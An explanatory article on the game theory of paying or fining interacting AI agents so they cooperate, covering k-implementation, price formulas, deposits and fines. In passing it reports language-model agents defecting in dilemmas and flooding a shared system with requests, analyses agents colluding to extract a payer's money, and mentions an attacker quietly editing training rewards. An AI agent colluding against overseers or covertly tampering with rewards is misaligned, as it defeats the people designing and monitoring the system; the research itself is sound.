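# What it costs to steer interacting AI agents toward cooperation by changing their payoffs

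## What it means to steer agents by changing payoffs

To steer agents by changing their payoffs, an outside party changes what each agent gains from the possible outcomes and leaves the agents to choose. Governments do this with subsidies and fines, and a developer can do it by editing the rewards from which a set of AI agents learns. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In mechanism design, the best-known branch of game theory that deals with incentives, a central party writes the rules of the interaction. Here the interaction already exists, and the outside party, called the payer below, can only change its payoffs. The payer, which may be a regulator or an attacker, has a target outcome, the combination of actions it wants the agents to choose. The main question is how little the payer can spend to reach that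 outcome.

AI agents that work for different owners have made the question practical. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated environments in which several users' agents had to share resources such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, they sent it up to 30 automated requests a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that held back alone would presumably have lost its place to the others.

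An organisation that owns all the agents can simply reprogram them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that no single organisation has this control once several put agents into a shared environment, and that misaligned incentives then cause new failures. Aligning each agent better with its own user does not remove the problem because, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents that serve their owners faithfully will still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge. They also doubt that anyone can fix this by modifying the agents' objectives when self-interested companies develop those agents independently. A payment avoids that difficulty because it leaves the objective alone. An agent that tries to earn money for its owner still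 does so after the payer arrives, and only the amounts attached to each outcome change.

### Games, equilibria and learners

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents everything the agent cares about in that outcome, including any dislike of exploiting others.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. A game can have several equilibria, some much better for everyone than others. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. A dominant strategy is an action that dominates every alternative, and it is strictly dominant if it is always better than each of them. An action is dominated if some single alternative dominates it, and undominated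 if none does.

To play its part in a Nash equilibrium, an agent has to expect the others to play theirs, and that expectation is unreliable when there are several equilibria. An agent can avoid dominated actions without predicting what the others will do. For that reason, *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004), which set out the payer's problem in its basic form, assumes only that agents do not use dominated strategies.

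Many AI agents do not analyse a game before they play it; they adjust as they go. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average shortfall against its best fixed action in hindsight tends to zero. Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff, $a_i^t$ for its action in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ for everyone else's. Its average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a,a_{-i}^{t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_i^{t},a_{-i}^{t})\right].$$

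If a payer is involved, $u_i$ includes the payments. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a mild assumption because several well-known learning algorithms satisfy it.

### Two games

In the stag hunt, two agents each choose between Stag, which succeeds only if both choose it, and Hare, which succeeds whatever the other agent does. The payoff rules are the same for both agents, so a table of one agent's payoffs is enough.

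| Own action | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Mutual Stag and mutual Hare are both Nash equilibria, because an agent that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. Neither action is dominant. An agent that puts probability $p$ on the other playing Stag expects $4p$ from Stag and 3 from Hare, so it prefers Stag only when $p$ is above three quarters. If each agent thinks the other has more than a one-in-four chance of playing Hare, both will play Hare and get 3 instead of 4.

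In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents choose between cooperating and defecting.

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An agent gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each agent then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

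Hammond and colleagues draw a similar contrast between miscoordination, where agents with the same or largely shared goals fail to cooperate, and conflict, where their goals differ. Language models have both problems. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them from 2025, that were told to maximise their own points. In one-shot dilemmas, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. In a stag hunt, both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes stories with the structure of simple games, pairing each model with itself. The pairs reached the best joint outcome in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and only 57% of the stag hunts, so agents evidently don't always reach a good outcome just because it is an equilibrium.

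How much a payer has to spend depends heavily on the game. In the stag hunt, an agent that is sure the other will play Stag gains nothing by switching away from it. The payer only has to remove the fear of ending up alone, which it can do by promising to compensate a lone Stag player. If the promise works, nobody ends up alone and the payer owes nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is sure the other will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. A payer that can only add to payoffs must therefore give each agent at least 2 whenever both cooperate, or 4 in total. That happens to equal the agents' entire joint gain from moving from mutual defection, where their payoffs total 2, to mutual cooperation, where they total 6. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove the general rule that an outcome of a finite game can be brought about at zero cost exactly when it is already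 an equilibrium.

### Four aims

The cost also depends on how firmly the payer wants to secure the target. Researchers have pursued four aims, listed here roughly in order of strength.

1. Make the target an equilibrium. The stag hunt needs no payment for this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payer can promise each agent 2 if both cooperate, so that cooperating with a cooperator yields 5, the same as defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium as well, so the payer has bought itself a game that resembles the stag hunt.
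2. Make the target the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the payer can promise one of the agents 3.1 for playing Stag alone. That agent then prefers Stag whatever happens, and the other agent, if it can work this out, prefers Stag too.
3. Make the target action dominant for every agent. The payer extends the 3.1 promise to both agents, and neither has to predict the other any more.
4. Make learners converge to the target. The agents play repeatedly and adapt, and the payer wants the share of rounds they spend at the target to approach one. Zhang and colleagues call this the steering problem.

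The payer offers 3.1 rather than 3 for playing Stag alone because the extra 0.1 makes Stag strictly dominant. At exactly 3, Stag would be only weakly dominant, since it ties with Hare when the other agent plays Hare and beats it when the other plays Stag. Mutual Hare would remain an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to Stag would still get 3. Two no-regret learners could then play Hare forever with zero regret, as no fixed action would have earned either of them more. Zhang and colleagues meet the same gap in general and close it with a small bonus for the target action, which makes it strictly dominant. With 3.1 on offer, every round of mutual Hare adds 0.1 to each agent's regret, so no-regret learners can play it in only a vanishing share of rounds. The order of the list therefore holds only if dominance is strict, and strict dominance by a fixed margin is enough for convergence.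 A unique equilibrium is a weaker guarantee, because no-regret learners need not settle on a Nash equilibrium even when there is only one.

### Ways of counting the cost

"Cost" has at least five meanings in this literature. It can mean what the payer promises, what it pays at the target, the most it could owe given some assumption about the agents, its average payment per round of repeated play, or the size of the change it makes to the payoffs. These measures can differ widely. The table gives them for the two games when the payer makes the cooperative action strictly dominant for both agents by a margin of 0.1. In the stag hunt, the payer promises 3.1 to a lone Stag player. In the prisoner's dilemma, it promises 2.1 to each agent if both cooperate and 1.1 to a lone cooperator.

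| Measure | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total promised for any one outcome | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Realised payment at the target | 0 | 4.2 |
| Most the payer owes if agents avoid dominated actions | 0 | 4.2 |
| Average per round with no-regret learners, in the long run | approaches 0 | approaches 4.2 |
| Sum of all changes to the payoffs | 6.2 | 6.4 |

The edits to the two games are nearly the same size, but the payer pays out nothing in one game and something in the other. The right measure depends on who is making the edit. A regulator with a budget cares about the payments actually made. Someone who edits training rewards pays out no money, but has reason to keep the edit small to avoid distorting what the agents were meant to learn or, in an attacker's case, to avoid being noticed.

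The worst case in the third row is Monderer and Tennenholtz's $k$, which covers only agents that behave sensibly. If one agent malfunctions and plays Hare while the other plays Stag, the payer owes 3.1. Learners in repeated play routinely make such mistakes before they settle, so Zhang and colleagues track the average payment and also cap what the payer may offer in a single round.

### What the payer must be able to do

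In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the payer cannot redesign the game, force an action, remove an option or make the agents pay. They assume that the payer can observe the agents' actions and that the agents believe it will pay.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. A promise to a lone Stag player depends on what both agents did, so the payer must be able to observe agents that belong to different owners. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues found that incentive methods of this kind had yet to reach real settings with the infrastructure to monitor and reward agents. Agents are hardest to convince when steering costs least, because a payer whose promise never falls due can't build a record of paying, and the agents need some other reason to trust it. Even if the payer expects to spend nothing, it needs 3.1 in reserve, and agents that suspect the reserve is empty have no reason to change what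 they do. In the simplest versions of the problem, the payer must also know the agents' payoffs to work out how much to offer.

### What counts as payment to an AI agent

A designer can change the payoffs of an agent that is still in training by adding to its reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase. This is the most direct method because the reward shapes what the agent learns to pursue, but it requires access to the training process. Researchers have mostly tried it on small agents in simple environments.

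A payer without that access can credit money to the agent's owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economic layer in which agents transact at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. Money is the natural currency for a payer in that setting too, but it influences an agent only to the extent that the owner has made the agent seek a higher balance.

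Most experiments with language models use a third form, points stated in the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its total points, and Cobben and colleagues wrote side payments and penalties into the text of their scenarios. Whether a model treats such points as its payoffs varies and has to be tested. When Cobben and colleagues added numbers to the prisoner's dilemmas and to a second game of conflicting interests, the models' equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points on average and their socially best choices fell by 10.6. Given a prisoner's dilemma as numbers with no story, they chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. In the stories without numbers, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A payer that calculated its offer from the points alone would have paid the Claude pairs to cooperate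 when they were already doing so.

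## Promised payments that make an outcome each agent's best choice

Monderer and Tennenholtz call their version of the payer's problem k-implementation. Before the agents act, the payer announces a nonnegative amount $V_i(x)$ that it will pay agent $i$ if the agents' combined choice is $x$. The agents then choose as if their payoffs were $U_i(x)+V_i(x)$.

The money comes from outside the game. In a separate line of work, begun by the economists Jackson and Wilkie, the agents promise payments to one another with their own money. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) recounts that these promises do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. So an outside payer can still be useful when agents can pay each other.

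Let $O$ be the set of outcomes that the payer would accept, and let $\bar X(U+V)$ be the set of outcomes in which every agent uses an action that remains undominated once the promises count. The promises $V$ are a k-implementation of $O$ if

$$\emptyset\neq\bar X(U+V)\subseteq O\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(x)\le k\ \text{ for every }x\in\bar X(U+V).$$

The first condition ensures that agents that avoid dominated actions always reach an acceptable outcome. The second limits the total payment, but only at outcomes these agents might reach, so promises for any other outcome can be as large as the payer likes without affecting $k$. The price of $O$, written $k(O)$, is the smallest $k$ for which a k-implementation exists. If there is no smallest $k$, the price is the limit that the payer can get as close to as it wants.

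### The price of a single outcome

If the payer will accept only one outcome $z$, the price has a simple formula. In a finite game in which every agent has at least two actions,

$$k(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i\in X_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\bigr].$$

Here $X_i$ is agent $i$'s set of actions and $z_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions in the target outcome. Each term is the most agent $i$ could gain by deviating alone from the target. No term is negative, because an agent can always keep its target action and gain zero. The proof shows that the payer can't spend less than this sum, and then gives promises that cost exactly this much.

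1. If $z$ is the only outcome left, $z_i$ is agent $i$'s only undominated action. In a finite game, every dominated action has an undominated action that dominates it, so $z_i$ must dominate all the alternatives.
2. The payer has no reason to reward agent $i$ for anything other than $z_i$. Removing such a reward makes $z_i$ look better by comparison and adds nothing to the bill.
3. Domination has to hold in the case where the others play their parts, $z_{-i}$. So $U_i(z)+V_i(z)\ge U_i(x_i,z_{-i})$ for every $x_i$, which means that $V_i(z)$ is at least agent $i$'s largest gain from deviating. Adding up over the agents gives the formula as a lower bound.
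4. To reach the bound, the payer sets $V_i(z)$ equal to that gain. For every other combination of actions by the other agents, it promises agent $i$ enough for playing $z_i$ to beat every alternative. If all payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, then $2M+1$ is always enough.
5. Now $z_i$ is at least as good as any alternative when the others play $z_{-i}$, and strictly better in every other case, so it dominates. Since every agent has a dominant action and plays it, the outcome is $z$, and the payer owes only the amounts $V_i(z)$.

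Step 4 of the printed proof is too loose because it requires only that the promises for other outcomes exceed the on-target payment by some positive amount in at least one case. In the stag hunt, this would allow a useless promise of 0.1 to a lone Stag player. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) restates the theorem with promises large enough to beat every alternative, and the result holds under that reading.

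It follows that an outcome has price zero if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. The price is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. This happens exactly when no agent can gain by deviating alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the theorem and this corollary to games with infinitely many actions, as long as the action sets are compact and the payoffs continuous.

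The price depends only on the target outcome and the outcomes where a single agent deviates from it. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 possible outcomes, but only 41 of them determine the price. For the other outcomes, the payer needs only a rough upper limit on the payoffs to make its remaining promises large enough.

This makes the formula usable in games too large to write out as a table. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, applied it to Manhattan, with the city as payer and two agents, a robotaxi operator and a public transport operator. The target was a combination of fares, routes and service frequencies that kept the total cost to society low. The required payment was the sum of the two operators' gains from deviating. Finding each gain meant working out one operator's best plan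 with the other's held fixed, which is itself a large optimisation problem. They solved a relaxed version, which gives an upper bound on what the operator could earn and therefore a payment that is certain to be sufficient. Feasible plans gave a lower bound, and in the case study the bounds on the payment were tight.

### Three worked examples

Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate the idea with two agents that each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A provider works at half speed if both agents choose it.

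| Own choice | Other uses fast | Other uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 6 |
| Slow | 4 | 2 |

The game has two equilibria, each with one agent on each provider, but the agents have no way to tell from the game which of them should use which provider. If both choose the fast one, they get 3 each. The payer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now gets 13 from fast and 4 from slow if agent 2 chooses fast, and 6 from fast and 2 from slow if agent 2 chooses slow. Agent 2 gets 4 from slow and 3 from fast if agent 1 chooses fast, and 12 from slow and 6 from fast if agent 1 chooses slow. Fast is therefore dominant for agent 1 and slow is dominant for agent 2, so they use different providers and the payer owes nothing.

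Promises of 10 are more than the game requires. Agent 1 needs 1 to be as well off on a crowded fast provider as alone on the slow one, and agent 2 needs 4 to be as well off on a crowded slow provider as alone on the fast one. Smaller promises would also cost nothing, but the size of the promises matters a good deal once agents make mistakes or collude.

In the stag hunt, neither agent gains by leaving mutual Stag, so both terms of the formula are zero. A promise of 3 to a lone Stag player is enough, because the definition requires only weak dominance.

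In the prisoner's dilemma, both terms are 2 and the price is 4. Paying each agent 2 for mutual cooperation only makes cooperating as good as defecting when the other agent cooperates. For cooperating to dominate, it must be better than defecting when the other agent defects, so the promise to a lone cooperator must be more than 1. At exactly 1, the two choices would give the same payoffs in every case, but 1.1 is enough. This promise adds nothing to the price because no agent ends up cooperating alone. The same formula gives a price of 1 for the outcome in which one particular agent cooperates and the other defects, and 0 for mutual defection.

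### Random choices and private information

An equilibrium may require agents to randomise. In one equilibrium of the congestion game, each agent picks the fast provider with probability 0.8 and expects 3.6 from either choice. If the payer can see the probabilities themselves, this equilibrium also has price zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest this is realistic when the payer is a system administrator who can read the programs that users submit, including the instruction that makes the random choice.

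A payer that sees only the resulting actions can't tell whether an agent randomised as it should have. The payer can instead draw an action for each agent from the equilibrium probabilities, recommend it privately, and promise a large sum to any agent that obeys when another agent does not. If everyone obeys, the payer pays nothing.

The method also works for correlated equilibria, where a mediator draws the agents' actions jointly and no agent gains by disobeying if the others obey. Such equilibria can be better than anything the agents reach by randomising separately. In the congestion game, the payer can toss one coin to decide who gets the fast provider. Each agent's expected payoff is then 5 instead of 3.6, and the payer still owes nothing.

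When payoffs are known, a large enough budget can bring about any outcome, but when agents have private information, sometimes no budget is enough. Suppose an agent's payoffs depend on a signal that only the agent sees, and the payer wants it to play a different action after each of two signals. The payer sees the action but not the signal, so it has to make the same promises in both cases. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, the agent should play U after the first signal, although D would give it 7 more against one of the other agent's actions. After the second signal it should play D, although U would give it 1 more against the same action. The payer would have to promise at least 7 more for U than for D and also at least 1 more for D than for U, which is impossible with any budget.

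Private information is harmless in an important class of auctions, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions. Bidders report how much they value each bundle of goods, and each winner pays the loss its presence causes the others. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, but with $m$ goods an honest bidder must state $2^m$ numbers. Other equilibria use simpler bids, which in effect cover only certain bundles. The payer can't see anyone's true values, but it can see whether a bid has the simple form. It promises a large sum to any bidder that uses this form when somebody else does not. Each of these simpler equilibria has price zero if the auction never gives a bidder goods that add nothing to its bid.

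### Mistakes, collusion and doubt

Agents that make mistakes can cost the payer more than the price. Monderer and Tennenholtz note the problem and leave it to later work, but its size is easy to work out for simple games. Suppose each agent in the stag hunt intends to play Stag but plays Hare by mistake 5% of the time, independently of the other. The payer owes 3 whenever exactly one of them slips, so its expected payment per game is

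$$2\cdot 3\cdot 0.05\cdot 0.95=0.285.$$

That is modest next to the 2 that the agents jointly gain by playing Stag instead of Hare, but the expected payment grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose ten agents play, Stag succeeds only if all ten choose it, and the payer promises 3 to every Stag player if anyone plays Hare. One slip then costs the payer 27. An agent collects if it plays Stag and at least one of the other nine slips, so the expected payment is $10\cdot 3\cdot 0.95\cdot(1-0.95^{9})$, or about 10.5, which is more than the 10 that the agents would jointly gain from playing Stag even if nobody ever slipped. A target with price zero can therefore cost more than the agents gain from it when many of them have to get it right at once.

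Larger promises cost the payer more when agents make mistakes. In the congestion game with the same 5% error rate, promises of 10 and 10 cost the payer 0.95 per game on average, while promises of 1 and 4 cost about 0.24.

Promised payments also give agents a reason to collude. The theory assumes that agents choose separately, and Eidenbenz and colleagues state that their agents do not collude. With promises of 10 in the congestion game, two colluding agents can both use the fast provider. Agent 1 collects 10 from the payer, and the pair gets $3+3+10=16$, compared with the 10 they would get by splitting up as the payer intended. If they share the payment equally, each has 8, more than either would have had at the target. Agent 2 has to trust agent 1 to share the money, since on its own it would prefer the slow provider. Two agents that serve the same owner would not need to share.

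With promises of 1 and 4, the agents gain nothing by colluding. They would get 7 in total if both used the fast provider and 8 if both used the slow one, compared with 10 at the target. In any scheme, colluders have nothing to gain if, at every outcome, their payoffs plus the promised payments total no more than they would get together at the target. The stag hunt also meets this condition, because if one agent played Stag and the other played Hare, they would get 6 in total instead of 8.

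If an agent puts probability $q$ on being paid and cares about its expected payoff, a promise must be $1/q$ times as large to have the same effect as one it fully trusts. At $q=0.5$, a lone Stag player must be offered 6 instead of 3. The price stays at zero, but the payer needs twice the reserve and pays twice as much for each mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payments fall due, a payer that keeps its word must pay 8 instead of 4. Raising the offer to offset doubt also risks collusion if the agents in fact trust the payer. Two stag hunters who fully trust an offer of 6 would gain by having one play Stag and the other Hare, which would give them 9 between them.

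Payments that only make cooperating tie with defecting also leave no room for error. If the payer in the prisoner's dilemma offers exactly 2 for mutual cooperation and has even slightly underestimated the gain from defecting, cooperating no longer dominates. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, point out that arbitrarily small extra payments can turn weak dominance into strict dominance, so the price is the same under both definitions. But a useful safety margin has to be larger, and a margin of 0.5 per agent raises the total payment in the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 5. In the stag hunt, agents already prefer Stag by 1 if they expect the other to play it, so the payer only has to raise a promised payment that it does not expect to make.

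### When several outcomes are acceptable

A payer often wants to prevent something but doesn't mind what happens instead. In the following game, the payer wants agent 1 to stop using C. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff first and agent 2's second.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| C | 11, 0 | −1, 0 |

If the payer insists on one particular outcome among the four that avoid C, the formula gives a price of 10 or 11, because in each of them some agent would gain a lot by switching. Accepting any of the four costs much less. The payer promises agent 1 a payment of 1 if the outcome is A and L. A then gives agent 1 11 and 0, while C gives 11 and −1, so A dominates C. The agents keep switching among the remaining four outcomes, and the payer never owes more than 1.

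Eidenbenz and colleagues give a similar game, in which each acceptable outcome costs 11 by itself but the set of them costs 2, and they note that the gap can be arbitrarily large. A payer should therefore include every outcome it would accept in its target. However, no simple formula gives the price of a set. For each unwanted action, the payer has to choose an acceptable action to dominate it. The cost of each choice depends on which of the other agents' actions survive, which in turn depends on the payer's choices for those agents.

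Monderer and Tennenholtz argued that finding the cheapest scheme is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The usual way to prove hardness is to translate a known hard problem into the new one. They started from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. From any formula they built a two-agent game which, they claimed, has a scheme costing at most 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

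Half of the claim is correct, because every satisfiable formula gives a game with such a scheme. But Eidenbenz and colleagues found that unsatisfiable formulas do too, so the game's price can't be used to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. They could not repair the argument. They also found a fault in Monderer and Tennenholtz's fast algorithm for a variant called exact implementation, in which every acceptable action must remain undominated. The algorithm raises an agent's payment by the same amount across all acceptable outcomes until the unwanted actions are dominated, which can overpay. In their counterexample, it gives a cost of 5 when 3 is enough.

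Deng and colleagues gave the first correct proofs of hardness five years later. One covers games with six agents, and the other needs only two but uses a broader notion of dominance, in which a random mixture of actions can also dominate an action. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, then proved hardness for two agents under the original definition, even for the question of whether the payer can succeed without paying anything.

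The proof starts from the exact cover problem, which asks whether, given some items and some three-item sets, one can choose sets so that each item appears exactly once. In the corresponding game, both agents have one unwanted action for each item and one acceptable action for each pairing of an item with a set that contains it. Agent 1's unwanted action for an item pays 2 against every acceptable action agent 2 has for that item, while agent 1's acceptable action pays 2 only if agent 2 has picked the same set. The acceptable action can therefore dominate the unwanted one for free only if agent 2's other acceptable actions for that item have been eliminated, which amounts to choosing one set to cover the item. The remaining payoffs force the choices to agree across the three items of a set and keep the agents from ignoring any item. A free scheme therefore exists exactly when an exact cover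 does.

Chen and colleagues proved that exact implementation, which Monderer and Tennenholtz had believed to be tractable, is NP-hard for two agents. They also proved that the general problem is hard even in large networks where each agent has only two actions and its payoff depends on just three other agents.

They also worked out which sets of outcomes cost nothing. Suppose each agent has a set of permitted actions. These sets form a promise-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent and every action outside its set, one permitted action is at least as good against everything the others are permitted to do. If each set contains one action, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The payer can confine the agents to such sets for free by promising each agent a large sum for using a permitted action when somebody else does not. In the game above, if C paid 10 against L instead of 11, the four cells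 without C would form a promise-Nash equilibrium. Confining the agents to those four cells would cost nothing, although none of the cells is a Nash equilibrium and each alone would cost 10.

This condition is quick to check for any given combination of sets. The zero-budget problem is hard because the payer has to search for a combination that passes. A payer with a list of acceptable actions for each agent can succeed for free if any combination of sets drawn from those lists passes, and two agents with 30 acceptable actions each have about $10^{18}$ such combinations.

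### What the hardness means in practice

None of this affects a payer with a single target outcome, since the formula gives the price directly. It also doesn't affect a payer whose acceptable set contains an ordinary equilibrium, because the price of that equilibrium is zero and, in a game small enough to write out, the payer can find it by checking each outcome in turn.

NP-hardness also describes how hard the worst games of a given kind become as they grow. Chen and colleagues repaired an algorithm by Eidenbenz and colleagues for exact implementation and proved it correct for a large class of games. The algorithm tries every way of assigning an acceptable action to each unwanted one. If two agents each have three acceptable and three unwanted actions, a computer can check all 729 combinations instantly, but with ten of each there are $10^{20}$ combinations.

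For larger games, the payer can settle for a good scheme that may not be the cheapest. Deng and colleagues studied a version of the problem that limits the payment to any one agent instead of the total. They wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard format that existing software handles well. With $n$ agents, its solution costs at most $n$ times the true minimum, because the cheapest scheme overall never pays one agent more than that scheme's total. In their experiments, the cost was much closer to the minimum. They also found a fast algorithm for supermodular games, such as the stag hunt, in which an agent has more to gain from a higher action when the others choose higher actions too.

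The payer can always price each acceptable outcome separately and choose the cheapest. This works, but the payer may spend 11 when 2 would be enough. The payer can therefore steer the agents despite the hardness results, which limit how sure it can be that it isn't overspending.

For AI agents that act by writing text or code, finding the best deviation may be a bigger obstacle than choosing among outcomes. Even the single-outcome formula requires the payer to know each agent's most profitable deviation, and such agents have far too many options to list. Testing deviations one at a time gives only a lower bound on the agent's gain. If the agent later finds a better deviation than the one the payer based its offer on, it has a reason to leave the target. Li and colleagues avoided this by bounding the gain from above, which was possible only because they had an explicit model of how the operators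 earn money.

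## Fines, deposits and payments among the agents

Rewards are expensive in the prisoner's dilemma because the payer owes a total of 4 whenever the scheme works. A fine applies only to defection, which stops if the fine works. Suppose each agent loses 2.1 whenever it defects. If the other agent cooperates, an agent now gets 3 by cooperating and 2.9 by defecting. If the other defects, an agent gets 0 by cooperating and −1.1 by defecting. Cooperating is strictly dominant, so both agents cooperate and nobody pays the fine.

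The same method works for any target $z$ in a finite game. The payer fines agent $i$ for each action $a$ other than $z_i$, and the fine has to be slightly more than the most that $a$ could ever gain over $z_i$:

$$F_i(a)=\max_{x_{-i}}\bigl[U_i(a,x_{-i})-U_i(z_i,x_{-i})\bigr]+\varepsilon .$$

If this number is negative, no fine is needed. The price formula for rewards counts only what an agent could gain while the others play their parts. A fine also covers every other case, so it can be larger than the reward, but it costs nothing when all agents play their parts. The fine depends only on the agent's own action, whereas a promise to a lone Stag player depends on what both agents did. With fines, the payer gains money from agents' mistakes instead of losing it. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma defects by accident 5% of the time, the payer collects 0.21 per game on average.

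A payer that can fine the agents can reach any outcome without paying anything, including outcomes the agents dislike. If it fines only agent 1 for defecting, agent 1 cooperates while agent 2 defects, and agent 1 gets 0 instead of the 1 it had under mutual defection. Agent 1 would not consent to this. To impose fines, a payer needs either the power to compel the agents or their agreement beforehand to bear the loss. A government has that power, but Monderer and Tennenholtz's payer does not.

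### Contracts and deposits

An agent has little reason to agree to a fine on its own. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma can bind itself to lose 2.1 if it defects. If both bind themselves, they cooperate and get 3 each. If only one does, it cooperates and gets 0, while the other defects and gets 5. If neither does, both defect and get 1 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the agents face the same dilemma when they decide whether to bind themselves.

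The contract in *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) avoids this problem if it takes effect only when every agent signs. If one agent refuses, they all play the original game, and the agent that refused gets 1 instead of 3. Fligler calls signing strictly dominant, which is a little too strong, because an agent's signature makes no difference if another agent refuses. Two refusals are therefore still an equilibrium, though a fragile one. An outside payer could remove it without paying anything, by promising 0.1 to any agent that signs when another does not.

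Nobody receives the money that a defector loses under such a contract, which also makes collusion unattractive. The contract can only lower the agents' total payoff, and it doesn't change their payoffs at the target outcome. If mutual cooperation already gives two agents their highest total, they can't do better together by defecting and sharing the proceeds. Fligler proves a similar result for a class of prisoner's dilemmas with many agents, in which no group gains by defecting even if its members can compensate one another.

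A signature does little to bind an agent that can vanish or has nothing to lose. The usual remedy is a deposit. In *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021), the agents pay deposits before playing the game. An observer then reports what happened, and each agent gets its deposit back minus any penalty. A program on a blockchain can hold the money, so the scheme works even if the agents are anonymous. For an agent that plays as intended, the cost is going without the money for a while, plus any penalties it receives by mistake.

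Those mistakes can be serious. Suppose the observer in the prisoner's dilemma judges each agent correctly 90% of the time. On average, a defector loses 90% of the fine and a cooperator loses 10%, so only 80% of the fine deters defection. To keep defecting 0.1 worse than cooperating, the fine has to rise from 2.1 to about 2.63, and each cooperator loses about 0.26 per game to false accusations. If the observer is right only 60% of the time, the fine has to be 10.5, and cooperators lose an average of 4.2 per game, more than the 3 they get from cooperating.

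Schwartzbach shows how a deposit scheme can compensate the innocent party. A seller who values an item at $50 decides whether to send it to a buyer for $100, and the buyer then decides whether to pay. Without deposits, the buyer would keep the item and not pay, so the seller doesn't send it. Suppose an arbiter settles disputes correctly 90% of the time. To make any deviation cost at least $100 on average, the buyer deposits $225 and the seller $56.25. A buyer who dishonestly refuses to pay loses the $225 if the arbiter is right and receives $25 if it is wrong, an average loss of $200. A buyer who refuses because nothing arrived receives $25 if the arbiter is right and loses the $225 if it is wrong, and so breaks even on average. The $25 comes out of the seller's deposit, so the scheme needs no outside money. If either side refuses to pay a deposit, no trade takes place.

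With an arbiter that never erred, deposits of $200 and $50 would be enough. As its accuracy falls towards 50%, the deposits grow without limit. They also grow with the amount the designer wants a deviator to lose. Schwartzbach proves that, for a broad class of schemes, the largest penalty must rise at least in proportion to that loss. In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect observation, a deposit of 2.1 makes defecting 0.1 worse than cooperating, and a deposit of 12 makes it 10 worse. Agents that might have unknown reasons to defect therefore need a lot of capital before anyone can rely on them.

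### Payments that always balance

Money taken from one agent can also go to another. In *Fair, Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment* (Polevoy and Dziubiński, 2022), a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma pays the cooperator slightly more than 2. With a payment of 2.1, defecting against a cooperator yields 2.9 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 2.1 instead of 0. Cooperating is then strictly dominant, and the outside payer never gains or loses money, even if an agent makes a mistake. The table compares the outside payer's account under the three schemes, each of which makes cooperating better than defecting by at least 0.1.

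| Scheme | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for cooperating | Pays 4.2 | Pays 1.1 | 0 |
| Fine for defecting | 0 | Collects 2.1 | Collects 4.2 |
| Lone defector pays the cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

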